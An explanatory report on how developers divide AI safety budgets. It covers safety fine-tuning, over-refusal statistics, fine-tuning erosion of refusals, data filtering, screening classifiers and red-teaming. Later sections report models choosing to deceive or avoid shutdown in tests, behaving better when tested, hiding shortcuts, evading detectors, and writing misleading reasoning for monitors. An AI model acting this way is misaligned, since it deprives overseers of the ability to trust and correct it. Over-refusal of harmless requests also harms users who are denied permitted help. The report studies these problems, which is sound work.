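Suppose the invented curve from the start of this section applies, the model gets a million harmful requests a year, each harmful answer does $20 of damage, and each example costs $10. If over-refusal costs nothing, the developer should stop at about 21,500 examples, where the violation rate is 2.2%. If each extra example also causes 30 needless refusals a year that cost $1 each, its full cost is $40, and the developer should stop at about 8,500 examples, where the violation rate is 3.4%.

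In the bare-refusal experiment in *Refuse without Refusal*, going from 256 to 512 examples cut violations by 3 percentage points, but it also cut answers to borderline prompts by 14 points. If users send 100 borderline prompts for every harmful one, the extra examples cause about 470 needless refusals for each harmful answer they prevent. That might be worthwhile if the harmful answers are instructions for making a weapon, but hardly if they are insults.

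Harmless look-alikes with helpful answers can make R′ negative, so they may still be worth buying after more refusals are not.

### What examples and computing cost

Li and colleagues report that fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on their small dataset took 0.99 GPU-hours, compared with 11.5 and 289.2 for the training pipelines of TRIDENT and WildJailbreak. The table uses a price of $2 per GPU-hour and shows what the data would cost if experts wrote every example at $100 each.

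| Dataset | Examples | GPU-hours | Training cost | Data at $100 per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less is Safer | 2,400 | 0.99 | $2 | $240,000 |
| TRIDENT | 19,000 or 26,000 | 11.5 | $23 | $1.9 million or $2.6 million |
| WildJailbreak | 262,000 | 289.2 | $578 | $26.2 million |

Language models wrote most of this data, so the datasets actually cost far less than the amounts in the last column. But data would still cost more than training at any price above about a fifth of a cent per example. Even for a model 100 times larger, training on the Less is Safer data would cost only about 8 cents per example.

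Zhu and Kang's *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* assumes the figure of $100 per example and applies it to two models trained with reinforcement learning for purposes other than safety. SkyRL-SQL, which writes database queries, used 600 examples and $360 of compute, so expert data would cost 167 times as much as the compute. MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model, used about 140,000 examples and $500,000 of compute, for a ratio of 28. Even at $10 per example, the data would cost more than the compute in both cases.

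These runs also show that reinforcement learning takes much more compute per example, about $0.60 worth for SkyRL-SQL and $3.60 for MiniMax-M1. Expert labour, at $100 per example, is still the main cost, but compute would cost more than synthetic data, which is a few cents per example.

Few prices are public for preference labels, expert red-teaming or synthetic safety data. A preference label should cost less than a written answer because the labeler only chooses between two answers. Red-teaming, where experts try to make the model misbehave, could cost more because the developer also pays for failed attempts. If an attempt costs $50, each success costs an average of $250 when one attempt in five works and $2,500 when one in 50 does. Each new failure therefore costs more to find as the model improves, and each further point of harm reduction also takes more examples.

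Zhu and Kang estimate that the industry spent about 3.1 times as much on data labelling in 2024 as on computing for leading models' final training runs. However, their labelling figure is the labelling companies' total revenue, which may include other work, and their computing figure leaves out experimental runs. Epoch AI estimates that final runs of released models accounted for about 10% of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research computing that year. If other developers divided their spending the same way, total research computing cost about three times as much as labelling.

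For a small safety dataset, experiments add little to the total cost. A hundred trial runs on Less is Safer would cost about $200, as much as two expert-written examples. Li and colleagues' method for selecting data takes 10.7 milliseconds per prompt, so it can process 19,000 prompts in less than four minutes on one GPU. A developer who pays experts should therefore spend freely on computing to find out which examples are worth writing.

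### How later fine-tuning erodes safety

Customers often fine-tune a finished model on their own data, which can weaken its refusals even when the data is harmless. For *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The violation rate rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of them.

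The violation rate depended heavily on the type of training data. With low-rank training, which adjusts only a small set of added weights, 1,600 general instructions from Alpaca raised the rate by a median of 22 points across seven of the models. School maths and medical exam questions mostly changed it by a few points, although maths raised it by 23 to 35 points in one Olmo model. General instructions may raise the rate more because they train the model to comply with many kinds of request.

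*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more safety data beforehand would prevent the damage. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on 0, 256 or 10,000 extra safety examples and then fine-tuned on Alpaca. The table shows violation rates.

| Extra safety examples | Before (%) | 100 Alpaca examples, all weights (%) | 100 Alpaca examples, low-rank (%) | 5,000 Alpaca examples, low-rank (%) |
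|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.2 | 75.4 | 2.4 | 44.8 |
| 256 | 0.0 | 85.7 | 24.5 | 58.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.0 | 59.6 | 11.0 | 31.2 |

The models with 256 and 10,000 extra examples looked equally safe at first, but the model with 10,000 had a lower violation rate after every kind of fine-tuning. The results for training all the weights probably overstate the loss of safety a careful customer would cause. With 5,000 Alpaca examples, that method cut the original model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, from 69% to 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Low-rank training kept the score at 65%, but safety still fell sharply.

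Testing a model before release can underestimate the value of extra safety examples. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025), Hsiung, Pang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B with different amounts of safety data, then fine-tuned it on 52,000 Alpaca examples or on 16,000 chat summaries. In some runs, they mixed in new safety examples equal to 3% of the fine-tuning data.

| Original safety examples | Violation rate before (%) | After Alpaca (%) | After Alpaca with safety data (%) | After summaries (%) | After summaries with safety data (%) |
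|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.3 | 55.3 | 31.7 | 55.7 | 17.7 |
| 1,000 | 21.7 | 56.3 | 30.7 | 48.7 | 6.3 |
| 5,000 | 6.7 | 41.3 | 23.0 | 36.7 | 3.3 |
| 7,774 | 3.3 | 32.3 | 21.7 | 29.7 | 2.7 |

When the original safety data grew from 5,000 to 7,774 examples, each one-point drop in the violation rate took about 830 additional examples if measured before the Alpaca training, but only about 310 if measured after it. A developer who expects customers to fine-tune the model should therefore use the violation rate after typical fine-tuning in the allocation rule.

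The wording of safety answers may also affect how long their benefit lasts. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) compared training on one fixed refusal with training on answers that explain why each request is harmful. Further fine-tuning raised Mistral-7B's violation rate on AdvBench from 24% to 87% if it had been trained on the fixed refusal, and from 11% to 70% if it had been trained on explanations. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rates rose from 49% to 75% and from 29% to 59%, respectively. The models trained on explanations ended up safer, but their violation rates rose by about as many points, so much of their advantage was already present before the further fine-tuning.

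### What it costs to restore safety

Repairing this damage takes few examples. Guo and colleagues brought violation rates back to 0% with 10 safety examples after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and with 50 after fine-tuning on 5,000.

*Safety at One Shot* reports a similar result for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Fine-tuning on harmless database queries raised its violation rate from 0% to 12.4%, and ten safety examples returned it to 0% with almost no loss of skill at the task. For a Mistral model fine-tuned on chat summaries, one safety example cut the rate from 45.2% to 18.5%, below the 23.6% it had before fine-tuning. Larger sets of safety examples improved safety little and made the models noticeably worse at the customer's task.

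Cao and colleagues' results suggest why so few examples are enough. They trained a simple classifier to detect harmful requests from each original model's internal state, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the request, it still separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly in all 138 versions. Just before the answer began, however, the internal states for harmful requests looked more like those for harmless ones, especially in models whose refusals had weakened most. Fine-tuning had not erased the information that a request was harmful, so a repair may only need to make that information trigger refusal again. The classifier's accuracy doesn't prove, though, that the model uses this information.

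Adding safety data during a customer's fine-tuning may work better than adding more beforehand. In *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough*, Ham, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained a base model on 10,000 safety examples and then on 1,000 harmless maths problems. The resulting model had a harmfulness score of 2.2% and a maths accuracy of 41.1%. Training on 1,000 safety examples and the same maths problems together gave a harmfulness score of 0.9% and a maths accuracy of 47.6%. This method suits companies that fine-tune models for their customers, because they can add their own safety data to every run.

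How much over-refusal these repairs cause is largely unknown, because the main tests in *Safety at One Shot* and *When Safety Routing Breaks* cover harmful requests and general ability but not borderline prompts. Xie and colleagues' reasoning model over-refused heavily after only ten safety examples, so a repair that brings the violation rate to 0% could leave a customer with a much less useful model.

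Ten expert examples would cost about $1,000 at the price above, and a provider could reuse them for every customer. Checking the repairs would take more work. By the rule of three, showing that a violation rate is below 1% takes about 300 prompts with no harmful answers. A provider with 1,000 customer models would therefore have to judge about 300,000 answers, plus more to test for over-refusal.

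### Where the calculation can go wrong

The allocation rule assumes that the developer knows how severe each harm is, but a wrong estimate changes the best total budget more than the best way to divide it. Suppose each drug recommendation in the chatbot example does $50 of damage instead of $500. The drug problem's best share of a fixed $500,000 budget falls only from $431,000 to $327,000. If the developer can choose the total, it should spend nothing on the drug problem, because the first $1,000 would prevent only $300 of harm. If the damage is $5,000 per recommendation, it should spend about $1.7 million. A developer with only rough estimates of severity can therefore divide a fixed budget fairly well but has little basis for saying it has spent enough.

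The rule also treats harms as independent, when training on one often reduces others. *Safety at One Shot* tested single examples from different categories on a model whose violation rate was 95.2% after harmful fine-tuning. Training on one refusal about illegal activity cut the overall rate to 0.6%, while one about malware cut it to 16.4%. Developers can allow for this by counting the harm each dollar prevents across all categories. A model that has never had safety training would probably benefit less, since these repairs could build on earlier safety training.

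Some failures are hard to measure, and an error in the measured rate leads developers to spend money on the wrong repairs. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) warns that searching answers for set refusal phrases misses some refusals by fine-tuned models, and that the size of the error depends on the model. A model that has only started to refuse in different words would look less safe, and the developer might pay for a repair the model doesn't need. If a model hides its dishonesty from the test, the measured rate is zero, so under the rule no money goes to fixing it.

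Finally, the rule works reliably only if returns diminish smoothly. In Pham and colleagues' results, the second 50 examples reduced harm by more points than the first 50, so a developer who judged the data by its first 50 examples would have undervalued it. Single runs can also mislead. With one of their selection methods, the attack success rate was 13.1% at 250 examples, 15.2% at 350 and 8.4% at 500. A developer who stopped at 350 because the rate had risen would have missed a large improvement.

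Cao and colleagues found that changing only the random seed moved the violation rate by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. Late in training, the next batch of examples may lower the rate by less than one point. To detect a gain that small, a developer has to average several runs at each amount of data and estimate the slope from the whole curve. These extra runs will often cost less than the data the developer is considering buying, because computing is cheap compared with expert examples.

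## How developers divide safety effort between training and other measures

Instead of paying for more safety fine-tuning, a developer could change the pretraining data, have the model reason about safety rules before it answers, screen inputs and outputs, or test for unknown failures. Under the rule of equal marginal returns, the developer should spend each additional dollar wherever it prevents the most harm. Published results suggest that screening is cost-effective against a few severe kinds of misuse, and that changing the pretraining data can alter model choices that extra safety examples barely affect. But few experiments compare two of these measures on the same model, so most comparisons are indirect.

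### Changing the pretraining data

A developer can remove dangerous material before pretraining so that the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this on 6.9-billion-parameter models by filtering out biology that could help someone make a weapon. They flagged documents with at least two terms from a keyword list. In one version, a small classifier then rechecked some of the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. The filtered models lost no general ability and resisted 10,000 steps of further training on the missing subject, whereas safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. This makes filtering most useful for models with public weights, which anyone can retrain.

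Filtering removes knowledge but doesn't teach a model what to refuse. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could still use dangerous information in the prompt. Filtering may even make refusal harder to teach, because a model that knows little about a subject, such as the sedative phenazepam, has trouble recognising it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), models trained without any documents on a dangerous subject struggled to learn to refuse only requests about that subject, and refused ordinary requests too. Removing only the dangerous tokens made refusal training more effective.

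Developers can also add text to the training data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1% of the training tokens. They then asked each model to choose between two actions, one of which was bad, such as deceiving people or avoiding shutdown. The model trained with the added documents chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 45% for the model trained without them. Removing most text about AI from the data cut the rate only to 31%.

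The difference persisted after both models received identical post-training, including about 150,000 safety examples. When the system prompt asked for good behaviour, the two models chose the bad action 9% and 34% of the time. This doesn't prove that the documents were more effective than the safety examples, because those examples mostly covered misuse by users and the test covered the AI's own conduct. The researchers had also based the documents on the test's scenarios, though bad choices fell from 40% to 6% on questions for which they had written none. The added documents lowered average scores on general tests by 2 to 4 points.

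In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) come closest to directly comparing a change to pretraining with more safety fine-tuning. They inserted short first-person reflections, based on a written set of values, into about 10% of the pretraining documents. They then fine-tuned their 3-billion-parameter models on a fixed number of examples, normally 300,000, and varied the share of safety examples from 0% to 60%. Attack success fell sharply at first, but only modestly once the share passed 5%, or about 15,000 examples. Extra safety examples had little effect on how the models resolved moral dilemmas about AI conduct, but the reflections reduced risky choices in those dilemmas by about 18 points.

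The reflections do not seem to have caused more refusals. In the smaller 1.7-billion-parameter models, over-refusal stayed between 13.6% and 17.2% across all versions of the method. But at that size the reflections improved choices in the dilemmas by only about two points, so the over-refusal figures and the best safety result come from different models.

Pretraining also did not make refusals last. After Minder and colleagues trained the finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples, the success rate of attacks using direct requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and the reflections gave no clear protection. Mixing in 3,000 safety examples brought the rate back to about 2%. A developer who invests in pretraining data therefore still needs refusal examples, and needs to include them whenever the model is trained further.

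Changes to pretraining add nothing to the cost of each answer. O'Brien and colleagues' classifier used 0.83% of the operations needed to train the model. The whole filtering run, however, occupied 80 GPUs for about a day and a half (2,880 GPU-hours), which is about 14% of the 20,000 GPU-hours that Tice and colleagues report for training a model of the same size. The two percentages may differ because GPUs sat idle during the keyword search. At $2 per GPU-hour, the filtering cost less than $6,000, and the developer can reuse the filtered data.

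Experiments with pretraining data take more compute, because testing a new filter can mean pretraining again. Adding documents late in pretraining avoids some of this. When Tice and colleagues used a tenth as much synthetic text, all in the last 1% of base training, the model chose the bad action 15.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2% when the documents appeared throughout.

A developer can combine data filtering with safety training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a developer that filtered its pretraining data and trained a separate safety model from the pretrained checkpoint. The developer then used that model and another trained for capability as teachers for the final model.

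### Reasoning about safety rules before answering

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company taught its early reasoning models to apply written safety rules. OpenAI first trained a model to be helpful, without safety data. It then put the relevant rules in the prompt and had the model reason about them before answering. Next, it trained on that reasoning and those answers with the rules removed from the prompts, so the model had to learn the rules. It then used reinforcement learning with a reward model that was given the rules. The method needed no human-written answers. OpenAI reported that o1, trained this way, was harder to attack than GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless requests.

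Results for smaller open models are much less encouraging. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested several methods on 2,500 difficult harmful prompts and 2,885 harmless ones. The version of SafePath they tested adds a short safety statement at the start of the model's reasoning and needs no training. STAR-1, SafeKey, RAPO and ThinkSafe train the model to reason about safety. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B.

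| Method | Attack success rate (%) | Over-refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9 | 6.0 |
| SafePath | 68.2 | 13.5 |
| SafeKey | 56.3 | 28.0 |
| STAR-1 | 41.0 | 45.5 |
| RAPO | 34.7 | 35.0 |
| ThinkSafe | 30.9 | 44.6 |

Safety gains from every method here came with more refusals of harmless requests (over-refusal). ThinkSafe cut successful attacks by 56 points and raised over-refusal by almost 39. The choice of method still matters, since RAPO did better than STAR-1 on both measures. The effect also depends on the model. On GPT-OSS-20B, which already refused many harmless requests, STAR-1 cut over-refusal from 44.9% to 14.8% but raised attack success from 26.5% to 71.7%.

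Ri and colleagues think the reasoning has little influence because whether the model refuses or answers is largely determined before it writes any. A simple classifier could usually predict the outcome from the model's internal state at the first reasoning token. Once the model had written a fifth of its reasoning, the outcome rarely changed. Similarly, in *Refuse without Refusal*, adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt barely affected over-refusal. Ri and colleagues tested only moderately sized models, and larger ones may make better use of their reasoning.

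The developer also pays for this reasoning with every answer. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning over Boundaries*, kept that cost low with a method that has the model plan a helpful answer, revise it for safety and then check it against all the rules. It raised Qwen3-14B's score from 51.0% to 62.9% with few extra tokens. An answer that breaks any safety rule scores 0, and a safe one scores

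0.3 + 0.7r,

where r is the share of the other rules it follows. A safe answer that follows none of the other rules therefore still scores 0.3, so the measure is fairly lenient towards over-refusal. The method's main advantage is that a company can change its rules without retraining the model.

A method that needs more computing is to generate several answers and keep the safest. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, sampled eight answers to each prompt and chose the one whose internal representation least resembled that of the model before safety training. Attack success rates fell by an average of 28% to 35%, depending on the test. This takes about eight times as much computing per answer, and scores fell by 8% on maths and 11% on general knowledge.

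### Screening inputs and outputs

A screening classifier can block a harmful exchange even if the model would have answered. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic trained such classifiers on synthetic examples based on written rules, mainly to prevent help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, these classifiers cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased the compute used for answers by 23.7% and the refusal rate on harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

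*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) greatly reduced the compute needed for screening. The final system starts with a probe, a very small classifier that reads the internal state the model has already computed. The probe passes the 5.5% of exchanges it flags as suspicious to a larger classifier. The table compares this system with earlier designs. A "serious flaw" means an attack that produced harmful answers to more than five of eight target questions.

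| Design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Serious flaws per million attempts | Real traffic refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036 |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050 |

The first row shows a later version of Anthropic's original system, which may be why its refusal rate is below 0.38%. The final system adds about 1% to the cost of answers.

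The drop in cost is more certain than the final improvement in safety. Testers found one serious flaw in 198,000 attempts on the final system. If that system were as weak as the first design, they would have found an average of 3.7 flaws, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none.

Screening appears to cause far less over-refusal than the training methods Ri and colleagues tested, but the figures aren't comparable. Anthropic measured refusals across ordinary traffic, very little of which concerns weapons, whereas Ri and colleagues used prompts chosen to detect over-refusal. An average across all users can also be low even if a few users are blocked often. Cunningham and colleagues' probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did, and the filters on Fable 5 interrupted about 35% of one set of long agent tasks.

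Screening also works only while the developer controls access to the model. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without the classifiers, so filtering the pretraining data is more useful for open-weight models. And a classifier that detects weapons advice won't stop an agent from deleting a colleague's files.

### Testing that finds new failures

Testing prevents harm only if the developer acts on the results. For example, when Anthropic tested a design that screened inputs and outputs with separate classifiers, testers found 13 serious flaws in 695,000 attempts. Their successful attacks showed that judging the two separately was a weakness, so Anthropic switched to a single classifier for the whole exchange. The change halved the rate of serious flaws and cut refusals of real traffic from 0.073% to 0.038%, though it raised computing costs by half until the next redesign.

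Serious flaws take more attempts to find as the system improves. Testers needed about 53,000 attempts per flaw on the first design, 113,000 on the second and 198,000 on the last. They spent 1,736 hours finding the single flaw in the last system. At an assumed $100 per hour, that is about $174,000, enough to buy roughly 1,700 expert-written examples at the rate used earlier.

Results also depend on who tests the system. In Anthropic's bounty programme, which pays people to find flaws, nobody found an attack on the third design that worked for all the target questions. Experts outside the programme found such attacks, but needed considerable effort and automated tools. A developer who stopped testing after the bounty programme would have overestimated the system's safety.

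### Paying once or paying for every answer

The best use of money depends partly on how many answers the model will give. Fine-tuning and pretraining changes are mostly one-off costs, while screening and extra reasoning cost more as usage grows. For a company that spends $1 billion a year on computing power to answer prompts, Anthropic's original classifiers would add $237 million and the newer ones about $10 million. Generating eight answers to every prompt instead of one would add about $7 billion.

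For $10 million, the company could instead buy 100,000 expert-written safety examples at $100 each. Screening might be the better buy if it blocks most attempts to get help with weapons, because the last of those examples would probably reduce such failures much more slowly than the first. A company that spends $1 million a year generating answers would pay $10,000 for the newer screening, the price of 100 expert examples. It would also have to develop the classifiers or get them from someone else.

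### What developers disclose about spending

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work on controlling AI systems smarter than people. It pledged to give the team, over four years, 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded it. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that the team never received the promised 20%.

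Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the team's share of the company's compute would have shrunk, because the pledge was for 20% of a fixed amount rather than 20% of each year's compute. Minder and colleagues cite an estimate that pretraining compute grows about fourfold each year. At that rate, the pledged amount would equal 5% of the company's total after one year and 1.25% after two.

Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismantled its mission alignment team, which it created to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Other teams may have taken over the work, so the closure doesn't show that OpenAI spends less on safety.

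Companies' accounts of individual safety measures leave out most of the information needed to compare budgets. Anthropic's summary of its newer classifiers gives the compute needed to run them and the hours of testing, but not the staff or compute used to develop them. OpenAI's announcement of deliberative alignment omits the number of training examples and the compute used. Neither document gives the share of company resources devoted to safety.

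Outside ratings don't show how companies divide their money between fine-tuning and other work. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, for example, assesses areas such as policies, governance and disclosure. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, the Summer 2026 index gave Anthropic a C+ and OpenAI a C, with a D+ for both on existential safety.

### Three views on where to spend next

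Some researchers think developers can already teach basic refusal at little expense and should spend new money elsewhere. Minder and colleagues argue that developers should shape a model's values from the start of pretraining instead of correcting them afterwards. Their best evidence is that raising the share of safety examples above 5% added little protection from attacks and barely changed the models' choices in dilemmas. Wang and colleagues, who made STAR-1, showed that 1,000 examples can teach a reasoning model to refuse most harmful requests.

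The strongest objection to small-scale safety fine-tuning is that it often teaches models to refuse indiscriminately. Ri and colleagues' version of Qwen3-8B trained on STAR-1 still failed on 41% of the hardest prompts and refused 45.5% of harmless ones. Reducing both figures might take more fine-tuning, with harder attacks and harmless prompts that resemble them.

Others would keep training because the remaining failures are rare and serious. In Tan and colleagues' work on dangerous facts, safety kept improving up to 100,000 examples, which supports this position. Anthropic has taken a similar view of agents, and the best evidence for that view is its Mythos 5 experiment with extra tasks that teach limits.

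A developer can aim training only at failures it knows about. As failures become rarer, finding the next one may take more work than training against it, as Anthropic's 1,736 hours of testing suggest. Some failures could also seem rarer than they are because the model recognises tests and behaves better in them.

That possibility supports a third view, that training can hide failures and developers should spend more on detecting them. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) quotes a researcher who said that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Google and OpenAI both avoid penalising models' written reasoning because doing so could hide failures. The best evidence is that Google once applied such a penalty by accident, and the model then took far more shortcuts without mentioning them.

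The main difficulty is that detecting a problem doesn't fix it. If the developer trains the model to avoid whatever the detector finds, the model may learn to evade the detector. The model's written reasoning may also be the wrong thing to monitor, because Ri and colleagues found that it often has little effect on the decision to refuse. Probes of the model's internal state could be more informative. Anthropic's screening system already uses one, but that probe looks for dangerous content and hasn't been shown to catch a model that is deceiving its developer.

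### The dispute over unreleased models

In November 2026, Mills reported for Axios that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. More than two dozen sources described models that were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some of these models reportedly hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

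The sources were anonymous and Mills published no test results, so outsiders can't tell how often the models behaved this way. But a named researcher, Marks, has expressed the same concern, saying that nobody can yet align such models dependably and that current methods only "nudge AIs towards better behavior" (Fortune, 2026). If Marks is right, more fine-tuning might make failures less frequent without making a very capable model safe enough to release.

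OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. It had already slowed the release of Astra in August because it couldn't rule out critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In September, OpenAI decided to release Astra broadly but limit its strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

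Anthropic replied to Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility starts in training. It said it might slow down or hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage, and gave the example of delaying a recent model's pretraining to allow more security work. In August, it had said it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report.

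Keeping a model internal protects the public from misuse by outside customers, but employees may still use it extensively. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic used an unreleased model heavily for coding, agent tasks and generating data. If that model behaves badly, it could damage the company's systems or the data used to train later models. A developer that withholds a model for safety reasons would still need agent training, monitoring and secure test environments, though it could spend less on screening customers' requests.
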